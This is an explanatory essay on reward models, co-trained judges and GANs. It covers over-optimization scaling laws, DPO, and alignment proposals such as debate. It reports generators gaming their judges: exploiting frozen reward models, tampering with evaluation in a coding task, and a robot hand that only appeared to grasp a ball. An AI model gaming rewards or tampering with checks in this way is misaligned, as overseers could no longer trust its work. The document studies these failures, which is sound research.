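Developers of image generators also train against frozen judges, such as PickScore, a model that predicts which of two images people would prefer. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined Flow-GRPO, a method that trains the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 3 to maximise a judge's score. With PickScore as the reward, the average score rose from 21.70 to 22.82, but human raters found the image quality worse than before training. With a reward for legible text, the share of text that text-recognition software recognised rose from 0.58 to 0.91, but the images became less attractive. Such judges tend to favour particular features, such as oversaturated colours, and the generator learns to exaggerate them.

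Mao and colleagues compared two ways of limiting the damage. A KL penalty kept the generator close to its starting point but lost most of the gain, with PickScore reaching only 21.84. Their own method, Adv-GRPO, updates the judge. For each prompt, they made eight reference images with the image generator Qwen-Image. Whenever the generated images scored higher on average than the references, they treated this as a sign of exploitation and adjusted the last two layers of PickScore's image network to separate the two sets. PickScore ended at 22.78, almost as high as with the frozen judge, and raters preferred the Adv-GRPO images for quality in 70.0% of comparisons with Flow-GRPO.

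Updating the judge reduced the exploitation without ending it. Raters preferred the new images to those from the original Stable Diffusion 3 for aesthetics 72.6% of the time, but they still found the image quality lower. The update rule also assumes that the references are better than anything the generator can make. If the generator surpassed them, the updates would train the judge to penalize the improvement as if it were exploitation.

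The researchers got better results by replacing PickScore with a discriminator built on frozen DINOv2 features. A small added network learned to tell reference images from generated ones, and it was updated ten times for each generator update. Raters now preferred the trained model to Stable Diffusion 3 on quality and prompt matching as well as aesthetics, where it won 72.4% of the time. The score for legible text rose from 0.59 to 0.69, although the reward did not measure legibility.

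Raters preferred this version to Flow-GRPO with a frozen DINOv2 reward, which measured similarity to the reference images, in 66.3% of comparisons on quality and 75.2% on aesthetics. The comparison nearly isolates the effect of updating the judge, but the two rewards also use the features differently. The size of the rater study is also unclear, because Mao and colleagues report 12 judgments per image pair in the main text and three in the appendix.

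(Mao and colleagues also report an 85.3% win on aesthetics with the legible-text reward. They did not update a judge in that experiment. They added a second reward for similarity to the reference images.)

### ROAD and the judge's blind spots

A discriminator that trains continually can still miss the same errors for a long time. Li, You and Huang (2026) found this in *ROAD* while turning the text-to-image model SDXL into a one-step generator. The generator started from SDXL's parameters and then learned from an adversarial loss alone. Its discriminator ran each image through the frozen feature network DINOv3, mixed the features at random, and scored the result with small trainable networks called heads.

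Random mixing replaces each feature with a randomly weighted combination of several others. Earlier GANs used it to stop the discriminator from relying on a few dominant features, and they drew the weights once, before training. With the weights fixed this way, ROAD's image quality improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly got worse. Two standard remedies for a discriminator that memorizes its training images barely helped, lowering the best FID from 14.54 to 14.46 and 14.38.

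The three researchers then gave each saved copy of the discriminator a fresh random mixing. Real images scored about 5.0 higher on average than generated ones with the mixing used in training, but the margin fell to about 0 with a fresh mixing. This shows that the discriminator's judgments depended on one particular mixing, not that the mixing hid anything. The heads had been trained on one set of combinations, and even a perfect discriminator would fail if its inputs were scrambled.

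A second test gives better evidence of a blind spot. Li and colleagues trained new, simple classifiers to tell real images from generated ones using the mixed features. Both mixings were new to these classifiers, but they did worse with the one the discriminator had used throughout its training than with a fresh one. The remaining differences between real and generated images were therefore harder to detect in the discriminator's own feature combinations.

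We would expect this if the generator corrects only the errors its judge can detect. Suppose generated images are wrong by 1 on each of two features, and the mixing passes on the first at full strength and the second at a tenth. In a simplified model that Li and colleagues analyse, each error shrinks at a rate proportional to the square of this strength, so if the first shrinks by 10% per step, the second shrinks by 0.1%. After 100 steps the first error is practically zero, while the second is still 0.90 but appears in the mixed features as only 0.09. A new mixing that passed on the second feature at full strength would reveal the full 0.90.

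The remedy was to redraw the mixing every 5,000 steps while keeping the generator and the heads. After each redraw, the margin between real and generated images dropped to about zero, then grew again as the heads adapted. The best FID improved from 14.54 to 12.08, and quality no longer declined late in training. Redrawing every 2,000 or 10,000 steps worked about as well.

The remaining gain came from a new form of the R1 penalty. ROAD's discriminator gives each image many scores, one for each region and depth of features. The usual penalty applies to the slope of their average, so if one score has a slope of 3 and another −3, the slopes cancel and the penalty is zero. Penalizing each slope separately lowered FID to 11.03.

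SDXL has an FID of 19.29 on the same test, but the one-step images scored only marginally higher than SDXL's on two models of human preference. Redrawing also has a limit, because every mixing starts from the same DINOv3 features. If an error such as an extra finger does not change those features, it will not change any combination of them. A larger version of DINOv3 worsened FID from 12.08 to 16.33, which the researchers attribute to the balance between generator and discriminator.

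### What updating the judge leaves unsolved

Updating the judge corrects the error of giving high scores to outputs it has never learned to assess, because those outputs become training examples once the generator produces them often. The runaway answers in GAD were probably errors of this kind. The correction lasts only if the judge keeps training on old failures, and updating cannot fix errors that the judge is unable to detect, such as a subtle mistake in a proof.

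All these methods also score outputs on their resemblance to a reference rather than on their quality. Suppose the teacher gives a brilliant answer to some prompt 1% of the time and a passable one 50% of the time, while the student gives them 5% and 40% of the time. The ideal discriminator scores the brilliant answer at log(0.01/0.05) = −1.61 and the passable one at log(0.50/0.40) = 0.22. Training would then make the student's best answers rarer. A co-trained discriminator discourages the student from improving on the references in the same way that it keeps the student from drifting away from them.

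The references also make frequent updates practical. Because the training program tracks whether each answer came from the teacher or the student, it can label thousands of new comparisons at every step without anyone judging them. A reward model trained on human preferences has no such labels for the generator's newest answers, so updating it in the same way requires a person or another model to judge them.

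## Reward models for language models and the attempts to do without them

Developers who train on human preferences usually collect the judgments first, fit a reward model to them and freeze it, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its main weakness is over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Researchers have tried to fix this by updating the reward model or by removing it.

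### How RLHF works

RLHF usually starts from a language model fine-tuned on good example answers. This model, the generator, writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a person picks the better one.

The next step fits the reward model, a second language model with an added layer that gives each answer a score, r. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

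P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Scores of 2 for A and 1 for B give a probability of 0.73 that the person chooses A. The reward model's loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the person chose A and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if the person chose B. R3GAN's discriminator minimizes the same loss, with a real image in place of the preferred answer and a generated image in place of the rejected one.

In the last step, the generator writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring answers more likely. With the usual KL penalty for leaving the starting point, each answer x earns

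r(x) − β · log(p(x) / p_start(x))

where p(x) is the generator's current probability of writing x and p_start(x) is the probability it began with. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become eight times as likely loses 0.21.

The reward model stays frozen during this step, so the generator can exploit it like any other frozen judge.

### How true quality rises and falls

Measuring over-optimization requires the true quality of a generator's answers at many points in training, and collecting that many human judgments would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then fitted smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90%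 of those labels. Finally, they optimized a generator against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which they never used to train the generator.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, this curve fitted the gold score under reinforcement learning:

R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the penalty strength. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the true reward is 1 at d = 1, peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7, and returns to zero at d ≈ 7.4. At d = 10 it is −1.5, so the answers are worse than before training.

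Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the unchanged generator and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score followed d(α − βd). They chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, while α hardly changed under reinforcement learning. If β in the example fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak would move to d ≈ 4.5 and rise to 1.79. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were barely better than chance. Generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, so the larger one did not exploit the reward model faster.

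Random errors in the proxy explain only part of the curve. Suppose a proxy score is true quality plus noise of equal variance, both normally distributed. An answer that scores 2 above average can then be expected to be only 1 above average in quality. Quality would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would still rise. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

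The KL penalty did not solve the problem. It changed how far the generator moved from its starting point, but the gold score at a given distance was the same as without a penalty, so the effect was like stopping training early. This result may depend on the experiment's settings.

The experiment probably understates the problem in real RLHF. It treats the gold judge's scores as the truth, so it cannot represent cases where people's choices differ from what they want. The gold judge's labels also contain no random disagreement. The proxies have the same architecture as the gold judge, so they may share some of its errors.

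### Reward models refreshed between rounds

The proxies learned only from the starting model's answers. In practice, developers often collect new comparisons after a round of RLHF, retrain the reward model and run another round. Gao and colleagues extended their curve to this case. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the final reward is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the example, four rounds would move the peak from d ≈ 2.7 to d ≈ 10.9 and raise it from 1.36 to 5.4, four times the gain from one round. This assumes that each round repeats the original curve with the same constants and that the distances add.

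*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on small models. The generator had 410 million parameters, the reward models 70 or 160 million, and the gold judge 7 billion. In each round, the gold judge labelled new answers to 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, the score stayed positive even at large divergences, provided each round restarted from the original generator. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimization remained after the fourth under every method tested.

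The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. That gave the fourth reward model four times as much data as the first, which would help by itself. But reward models trained only on the latest comparisons also avoided the collapse, so fresh data helped even when the amount of data stayed the same.

Starting each round from the previous round's generator, as the formula assumes, worked worst. The generator over-optimized in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to its answers becoming less varied, which leaves few distinct answers for reinforcement learning to select from. Gains therefore don't simply add up across rounds if training in any round continues after the gold score has peaked.

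### Reward models updated during training

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates a reward model at every step while training small language models on mathematics. The reward model receives the problem, the correct answer and the generated solution. For each update, a rule-based checker picks a correct solution from the generator's latest batch, and another language model rewrites it so that it ends in a wrong answer. The reward model then learns to score the correct version higher. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

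| Reward during training | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6% | 29.6% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.6% | 34.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Co-trained reward model | 58.1% | 34.9% |

With the frozen judge, the Qwen model's rewards jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120, just as its accuracy began to collapse. With the co-trained judge, they stayed around 0.5. (The paper's headline figure for the frozen judge, an average of 38.9% over five tests, doesn't match its own results, which average 29.2%.)

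This is strong evidence that updating can stop a judge from being exploited, but the setting is unusually favourable. The checker that supplied the labels could also serve as the reward, and did almost as well by itself. Why the updates worked is also unclear, because the wrong solutions were made by rewriting correct ones and were not the generator's own exploits.

Updating is harder when no program can check which answers are good. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model as a counsellor, using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. The score from the reward model rose throughout training, but the Qwen model's score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of its replies that began with "Okay" grew from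 almost none to about 60%.

The team listed the habits the generator had picked up and made about 15,000 new comparisons in which the rejected reply showed at least one of them. They added these to the original 30,000 or so, retrained the reward model and trained the generator again. The benchmark score rose and fell as before, and most of the generator's bad habits were new.

No person labelled the new comparisons. In each one, the preferred reply was one that the old reward model had scored highly and that showed none of the listed habits. Any unlisted error in the old model could therefore pass into the new one. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the gold judge gave correct labels in every round, which may be why refreshing helped more there. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says that joint updates keep the judge's training data close to the generator's output,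 and describes versions that need no new human labels at each step. The counselling result is a reason to be cautious about such versions. For images, *Fake it till You Make it* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) avoided human comparisons by retraining the reward model each round to separate a few hundred chosen images from the generator's latest ones.

Accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to whether a generator can exploit a reward model, because the generator searches for the judge's rare errors, which barely affect average accuracy on ordinary answers. The counselling reward models scored 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% after. The mathematics judge scored 89.4% when frozen and about 89.7% while co-trained, yet only the frozen one failed. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) hardened reward models with adversarial training in the other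 sense, on inputs altered to fool them. The most heavily hardened model had a worse loss on held-out data than the ordinary reward model, but generators trained against it drifted less, and a language model rated their answers higher.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It begins with the formula given earlier for the best generator under a frozen score r and a penalty of strength β, p(x) = p_start(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z. Solving for the score gives

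r(x) = β · log(p(x) / p_start(x)) + β · log Z

The change in an answer's probability therefore acts as its score. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels log Z, because both answers respond to the same prompt. If A is the preferred answer and B the rejected one, the loss is

L = −log σ( β · log(p(A)/p_start(A)) − β · log(p(B)/p_start(B)) )

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. With β = 0.1, doubling A's probability and halving B's lowers it to 0.626.

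Like next-token prediction, DPO trains the model on a fixed dataset, without a second network to score the model's new answers. If over-optimization came only from a frozen reward model scoring answers unlike its training data, DPO should avoid it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports that overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. The team trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which differ from DPO only in their loss function, and tried seven penalty strengths for each. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As a model moved further from its starting point, its win rate rose and then fell.

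With weak penalties, win rates peaked about a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, so repeated examples cannot explain the later decline. Gao and colleagues' curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the results show a similar rise and fall, though not necessarily the same law. The decline also depended on model size and loss function. The smallest model over-optimized almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

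DPO also lacks a practical benefit of a fixed target. A falling diffusion loss shows that the model is improving, but Rafailov and colleagues found no strong relationship between DPO's loss and the quality of the summaries. After controlling for model size, they also found that models that ranked the comparisons more accurately did not tend to write better summaries.

A possible reason for the joint fall is that DPO's loss depends only on how the two answers' probabilities change relative to each other. Halving A's probability and cutting B's to an eighth gives the same loss of 0.626 as doubling A's and halving B's. Researchers call this fall in both probabilities likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, which the comparison gives no information about. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which training a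 model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raises the probability of "Yes".

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, proved that the same loss also follows from a weaker version of the RLHF problem, in which the penalty covers only answers in the dataset. In the solution to that version, each answer in the dataset keeps at most 1/e (37%) of its starting probability if some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. This condition is easy to meet because far more answers are outside the dataset than in it. To reduce displacement, they changed the penalty so that its effective strength doubles when an answer's probability halves. They report that this worked and that the method performed about as well as DPO. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) also attributes displacement to the loss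 not fully accounting for answers outside the data.

Some displacement may be harmless. Rafailov and colleagues found that summaries at first improved as the probability of the preferred answers fell, and got worse only after it fell further. A model can become less likely to write a particular good summary while becoming more likely to write other good ones.

DPO's record also helps explain why diffusion models could do without a discriminator. Training images are examples of what the generator should produce, and they determine the best prediction for every noisy input. A comparison only ranks two answers, both of which may be mediocre, and does not determine how the generator should behave on everything else. A fixed dataset can therefore replace a discriminator or reward model only if it contains enough information about the target.

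### Verifiable rewards

For some tasks, a program can replace the learned reward model. It can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, run unit tests on code, or check whether a solution to a puzzle such as Countdown obeys the rules. Rewards computed this way are called verifiable rewards. Baldo and colleagues describe them as the current standard in reinforcement learning for language models and write that they allow much longer training than preference models do.

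A checking program also makes mistakes, but they differ from a learned judge's. Hong and colleagues tested a rule-based checker called Math-Verify on 549 correct and 549 incorrect solutions. It accepted 345 of the correct solutions and 15 of the incorrect ones. It often rejected correct solutions because it could not extract an answer written in an unusual format. A small language model that was given the reference answer accepted 543 of the correct solutions and 58 of the incorrect ones.

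The language model is more accurate overall (94% versus 80%), but the rule-based checker may be safer to train against. Rejecting a correct solution wastes effort and pushes the generator towards standard formats, whereas accepting an incorrect one rewards an error, which reinforcement learning will make more common. Ordinary reward models that do not receive the reference answer scored 47% to 53% on a similar test, close to chance, so they could not have replaced the reference answers.

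Generators can also cheat a program that scores them. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses a coding version of Countdown in which the generator can tamper with its evaluation. Adding a discriminator trained on example solutions kept tampering rare, even though 10% of the examples contained it. Accuracy came close to that of a model trained on the true reward. With the discriminator as the only reward, accuracy barely improved. The program and the discriminator seem to have made up for each other's weaknesses, though the paper does not claim that combining them will always prevent reward hacking.

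Verifiable rewards come closest to training language models without a learned reward model, but they work only for tasks with known answers or reliable tests. Even then, a unit test checks only the behaviour its author thought to test, and comparing final answers doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound.

### Scoring answers that no program can check

Counselling, fiction and most everyday advice have no answer key. Developers increasingly score such work with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. A rubric for counselling might require a reply to acknowledge the patient's feelings, ask only one question, avoid a diagnosis and respond to any sign of danger. A reply that meets three of the four criteria could receive a reward of 0.75. People or language models write the criteria, often separately for each prompt. Baldo and colleagues cite the developers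 of DeepSeek and Kimi among those who use rubrics.

Rubrics make the standard explicit, so a developer can read and correct it. However, the model that applies them is still a learned judge, and training doesn't reward the generator for improving anything the rubric leaves out. Researchers published work on reward hacking under rubrics in 2026. Experts may also disagree about how to apply a rubric. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated language models' replies with a shared rubric.

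Their own method, Dynalize, keeps the preference reward model and adds a list of penalties that changes during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores, looks for undesirable habits among the high-scoring ones, and adds at most one new penalty. A smaller model checks every answer against the list. The reward is

r(x) − 0.5 · (number of penalties that x triggers)

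so a reply that scores 1.2 and triggers two penalties receives 0.2. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled answers trigger it any more. The table gives benchmark scores for two tasks, counselling and short stories.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

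The penalties greatly reduced the decline and raised the best score. Without them, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. This loss of variety resembles mode collapse. The generator's private reasoning also changed, although the reward model never scored it. By the end of training, 59% of its reasoning about stories named the online forum the prompts came from, up from 1%.

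Like a GAN, Dynalize in effect updates part of the judge on the generator's newest answers, but its updates are written rules. The method can respond to a habit only after the habit has appeared in several answers. Replies beginning with "Okay", for example, returned to their earlier frequency until a penalty explicitly covered them. Dropping unused penalties can also let an old habit return, the kind of forgetting that weakened Generative Adversarial Distillation. Dynalize also works only for faults that the language model writing the penalties can detect.

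That last limit is most serious for work that people can't check themselves, such as a long proof or a change to a large, unfamiliar program. The gold judge in Gao and colleagues' experiments is right by definition, so their curve doesn't measure this problem. They point to a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. More comparisons from the same viewers would have repeated the mistake. A model using a rubric to check whether the hand held the ball would have done no better if it saw the same view. Proposals such as debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a judge, are meant to make such errors easier to spot.

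## Arguments for and against applying the GAN record to alignment

Alignment researchers want judges for work that people can't easily check. Several proposals train the model alongside such a judge, or alongside an opponent that points out errors to the judge. Both pessimists and optimists about these proposals can cite the history of GANs.

### The pessimistic argument

The pessimistic argument has four premises:

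1. Training a generator against a co-trained judge was unreliable.
2. Researchers left the method for that reason once they had an alternative.
3. Alignment has no alternative for tasks that people cannot check.
4. Alignment training shares the features that made GANs unreliable.

The premise that GAN training is unreliable is true of most GANs before 2022 but only partly true now. BigGAN's developers had to stop training before it collapsed, and the adversarial flow models of 2026 still needed the discriminator reloaded by hand. However, R3GAN trained well on several datasets with a discriminator alone.

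The claim about researchers' motives is weaker. Dhariwal and Nichol did cite instability, but cost, fashion and newer architectures also favoured diffusion. Gwern argues that researchers abandoned GANs without showing that these models fail at scale. He adds that people were saying diffusion scaled better when nobody had published a scaling law for any GAN.

Alignment lacks an alternative that image generation had. Diffusion developers had a dataset of correct examples, but no such dataset exists for proofs that nobody can follow, and no program can check most everyday advice. The lack of an alternative doesn't make a method fail, however. Image researchers could easily give up on GANs, whereas developers without a substitute have more reason to try to make co-trained judges work, and also to tolerate unreliable ones.

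Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether alignment training shares the features that made GANs unreliable.

### The optimistic argument

Optimists can point out that adversarial training now works well when the generator starts from a pretrained model, the developers regularize one or both networks, and the discriminator keeps training on fresh output. Alignment training can meet similar conditions, because language models are already pretrained and developers can add penalties and update the judge.

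The benefit of pretraining carries over least well to alignment when the aim is to surpass the training examples. After diffusion pretraining, the generator's output already resembles the data, and an adversarial stage moves it closer. Alignment training often has to move a model away from its starting point, towards answers better than most people write. Local convergence proofs offer little reassurance in that case, and the judge has to score answers unlike any it has learned from.

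Regularization also serves different purposes in GANs and RLHF. A gradient penalty stabilizes training between the generator and the discriminator, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF only limits how far the language model moves from its starting point and does not correct the reward model's errors.

A GAN's success is not evidence that its discriminator is a good judge. BigGAN's discriminator was close to chance on real images it had not trained on, yet its generator produced the best ImageNet pictures of its time. *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize?* notes that the BigGAN paper does not report whether the larger JFT dataset improved the discriminator's generalization. GAN developers can discard the discriminator after training, but language model developers often want a judge that also works on new answers, for example to monitor a deployed model.

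### The cost and accuracy of labels

A discriminator's labels take almost no work to produce, because the training program knows which images came from the dataset. The full BigGAN trained for 165,000 iterations with batches of 2,048 before it collapsed, so its discriminator trained on at least 338 million real images, counting repeats, and as many generated ones. A person who spent one minute on each of 338 million comparisons would need about 2,800 years of full-time work. Gao and colleagues used 100,000 comparisons and had a model label them.

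Developers can replace human labellers with AI, which makes frequent updates affordable. But the labels then contain the AI's errors. The counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues suggested this, because retraining the reward model failed to stop the decline.

A GAN discriminator's labels are also always correct, because an image from the dataset is real by definition, whereas a preference label records which answer someone chose, which may not be the better one. Suppose 60% of people prefer a flattering answer with a factual error to a plain, correct one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits these preferences exactly scores the flattering answer higher by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Collecting more comparisons would make the estimate of this gap more precise, but the flattering answer would still score higher.

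Discriminators have a related limitation, because a biased dataset also gives a biased target. But a GAN's developers have usually accepted the dataset as the target, whereas people's choices are only a stand-in for what a language model's developers want.

### Matching a distribution or maximizing a score

Ideally, GAN training ends with a generator that produces each kind of output as often as it occurs in the data. Reward maximization instead favours the highest-scoring output, however rare it is in the data.

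Suppose a model can give three answers to a question. Answer A is good, with a true quality of 2, and B is acceptable, with a quality of 1. Answer C is a persuasive falsehood, with a quality of −5. People give A 60% of the time, B 39% and C 1%. The judge scores A and B correctly but gives C a 3, because C rarely came up in training.

The table compares a generator that matches people's answers with generators that maximize the judge's score under KL penalties of different strengths. The comparison uses the formula for the best generator under a frozen score, and all the generators start from people's answers.

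| Training | A | B | C | Judge's average score | True average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the distribution | 60% | 39% | 1% | 1.62 | 1.54 |
| Maximize, β = 1 | 78% | 19% | 4% | 1.85 | 1.57 |
| Maximize, β = 0.5 | 83% | 7% | 10% | 2.03 | 1.22 |
| Maximize, β = 0.2 | 29% | 0.1% | 71% | 2.71 | −2.98 |
| Maximize, no penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | −5.00 |

A judge's error on one rare answer hardly affects a generator trained to match the distribution, but it completely determines what a generator does when it maximizes the judge's score without a penalty. Optimizing mildly for the score improves the answers slightly, while optimizing harder makes them much worse even as the score keeps rising.

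GAN training and RLHF differ in degree. Like a GAN, RLHF with a KL penalty has a target distribution, which is the starting model's distribution reweighted by the judge's scores. A GAN's generator is also trained at each step to maximize the current discriminator's score, and it ends up matching the data only because the discriminator changes in response.

Developers have a good reason to maximize the judge's score anyway. With a correct judge, the maximizer would always give answer A and reach a quality of 2, while the generator that matches people's answers would stay at 1.54. A GAN's record of matching data is therefore weak evidence about the harder task of producing answers better than those in the data.

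### Grace's argument from generated faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that human value is fragile. If a designer left out one component, such as boredom, an AI's preferred future might repeat the same perfect moment again and again. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) responds that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face, yet models that learn to generate faces from photographs do not leave out noses.

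Grace took her examples from This Person Does Not Exist, a website of StyleGAN-generated faces. She showed eight of them without selecting the best, and all looked ordinary, though she recalled once seeing a face of neon green goo. She argued that a person listing human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose. A model that learns from many examples is more likely to make small errors than to leave out something like this, and Grace thinks that values slightly different from ours could still lead to a good future.

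The essay drew many replies, including *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022). One common objection was that a model can generate typical faces without being able to pick out the most face-like image. A defender of the analogy answered that setting StyleGAN's random vector to zero, its most probable value, gives a normal face. Critics replied that the test should instead use the image that gets the discriminator's highest score, which they expected to look strange.

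One critic predicted that a GAN's faces would become strange if the discriminator stopped training while the generator continued. Later experiments with frozen judges support this prediction for other kinds of output. In Generative Adversarial Distillation, for example, training against a frozen judge led to runaway answers.

Another objection concerned rare failures. A critic guessed that one or two in a million faces from the website would be very unrealistic. Such errors hardly matter for pictures, since a visitor can reload the page and the developers can correct the model. But a system that made 100,000 consequential decisions a day with the same error rate would fail about once every ten days, and a single failure could be irreversible.

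Both sides of one exchange agreed that people are much worse at judging plans than faces, which they can judge almost perfectly. For example, if a thief replaces a diamond with a photograph of it, a camera may still show the diamond safely in its room. A judge trained on people's reactions to the footage would learn to approve of the photograph.

A collapsed GAN produces visibly bad images, and researchers can detect missing categories by comparing the generated images with real ones. There may be no reliable set of good examples to compare with plans that people misjudge.

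Defenders of Grace's analogy objected that future systems need not search for the plan with the highest score. They could sample realistic plans, much as an image generator samples pictures, and developers could keep retraining the judge as the planner improved. Critics replied that a system that imitates human actions is limited to plans people would think of. Steering it towards better plans makes the judge's errors matter again.

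The faces are good evidence that a network can learn a complicated concept that nobody could write down, but not that its version of the concept would stay accurate if another model searched for errors in it. Grace was mainly arguing that learned models do not leave out important features, so the objections limit what follows from her example but don't refute it.

### Mode collapse and reward over-optimization

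If GAN failures and reward over-optimization are the same phenomenon, evidence about one should apply directly to the other. Gwern and the computer scientist Boaz Barak discussed this in comments on Barak and Edelman's essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*.

Barak suggested that one AI could write code while another trained to find bugs in it. Training them jointly, as in a GAN, would require care to avoid a bad equilibrium, but he called this problem well understood. When another commenter disagreed, Barak explained that he meant researchers knew about the problem, not that they had solved it. Gwern asked for evidence that making BigGAN larger would not solve the problem. He also asked for evidence against Brock's explanation that modes go missing because each batch has too little variety.

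Barak replied by citing over-optimization in InstructGPT. He argued that a judge may agree closely with people on ordinary answers, but that maximizing its score leads to unusual answers on which the judge and people disagree. A member of the team that had measured over-optimization thought it was largely unrelated to GAN mode collapse, because the team's reward models had learned only from the starting model's answers, whereas a discriminator constantly trains on new outputs.

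The three-answer example helps separate the two failures. When the generator gives answer C 71% of the time, its frozen judge still scores C highest, which is over-optimization. An ideal discriminator trained on the latest answers, with people's answers as the reference, would give C a score of log(0.01/0.71) = −4.3. It would give A a score of 0.7 and B, which the generator now rarely gives, a score of 5.7. Small updates would move the generator back towards people's answers, but fully maximizing the new score would make it produce only B. The next discriminator would give B a low score and the missing answers very high ones, and the generator would switch answers again.

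Google's online course on GANs gives a similar description of mode collapse, in which over-optimization is one step in a cycle. Each version of the generator over-optimizes for one discriminator, the discriminator never learns to escape the cycle, and the generator's outputs rotate through a small set of types.

The cycle in GAN training continues because the discriminator forgets what it learned earlier. In *On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in GANs*, Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018) treat each new version of the generator's output as a new task for the discriminator. As the discriminator learns the new task, it forgets earlier ones, and they found that this forgetting and mode collapse are interrelated. A frozen reward model avoids forgetting because it is no longer trained, but this also prevents it from learning about new exploits.

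A frozen reward model needs correct labels for the generator's new answers, while a co-trained one also needs to keep recognizing old failures. Developers who start updating a frozen reward model may fix its errors on new answers but cause it to stop recognizing old failures. This happened with RARO, the reasoning method of Cai and colleagues, when they removed its store of earlier answers.

### Debate

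Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two models to argue against each other before a human judge. Each model answers a question, and then the two take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Debate is zero-sum, like the original GAN game, but both opponents are generators and the judge is a separate participant.

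Debate is meant to let the judge settle a question without checking everything. Suppose a dishonest debater presents a proof of 1,024 lines with one false step. The honest debater says which half contains the error, the dishonest one defends that half, and they repeat this on the disputed half. After ten rounds only one line is left, and the judge can check it.

Debate needs an equilibrium in which honest arguments win, so that neither debater can do better by lying. Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to analyse an idealized version. A judge limited to quick checks can verify answers to problems in the class NP from a single argument. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which includes working out who wins many board games with optimal play. The analysis does not show whether training would produce such debaters.

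"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with handwritten digits in which the judge was a small classifier that received only a few pixels of each image. One debater revealed pixels to support the true digit, and the other to support a false one. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters chose their pixels by searching through possible moves against a frozen judge, so no two networks had to learn together, and the experiment did not test that kind of training.

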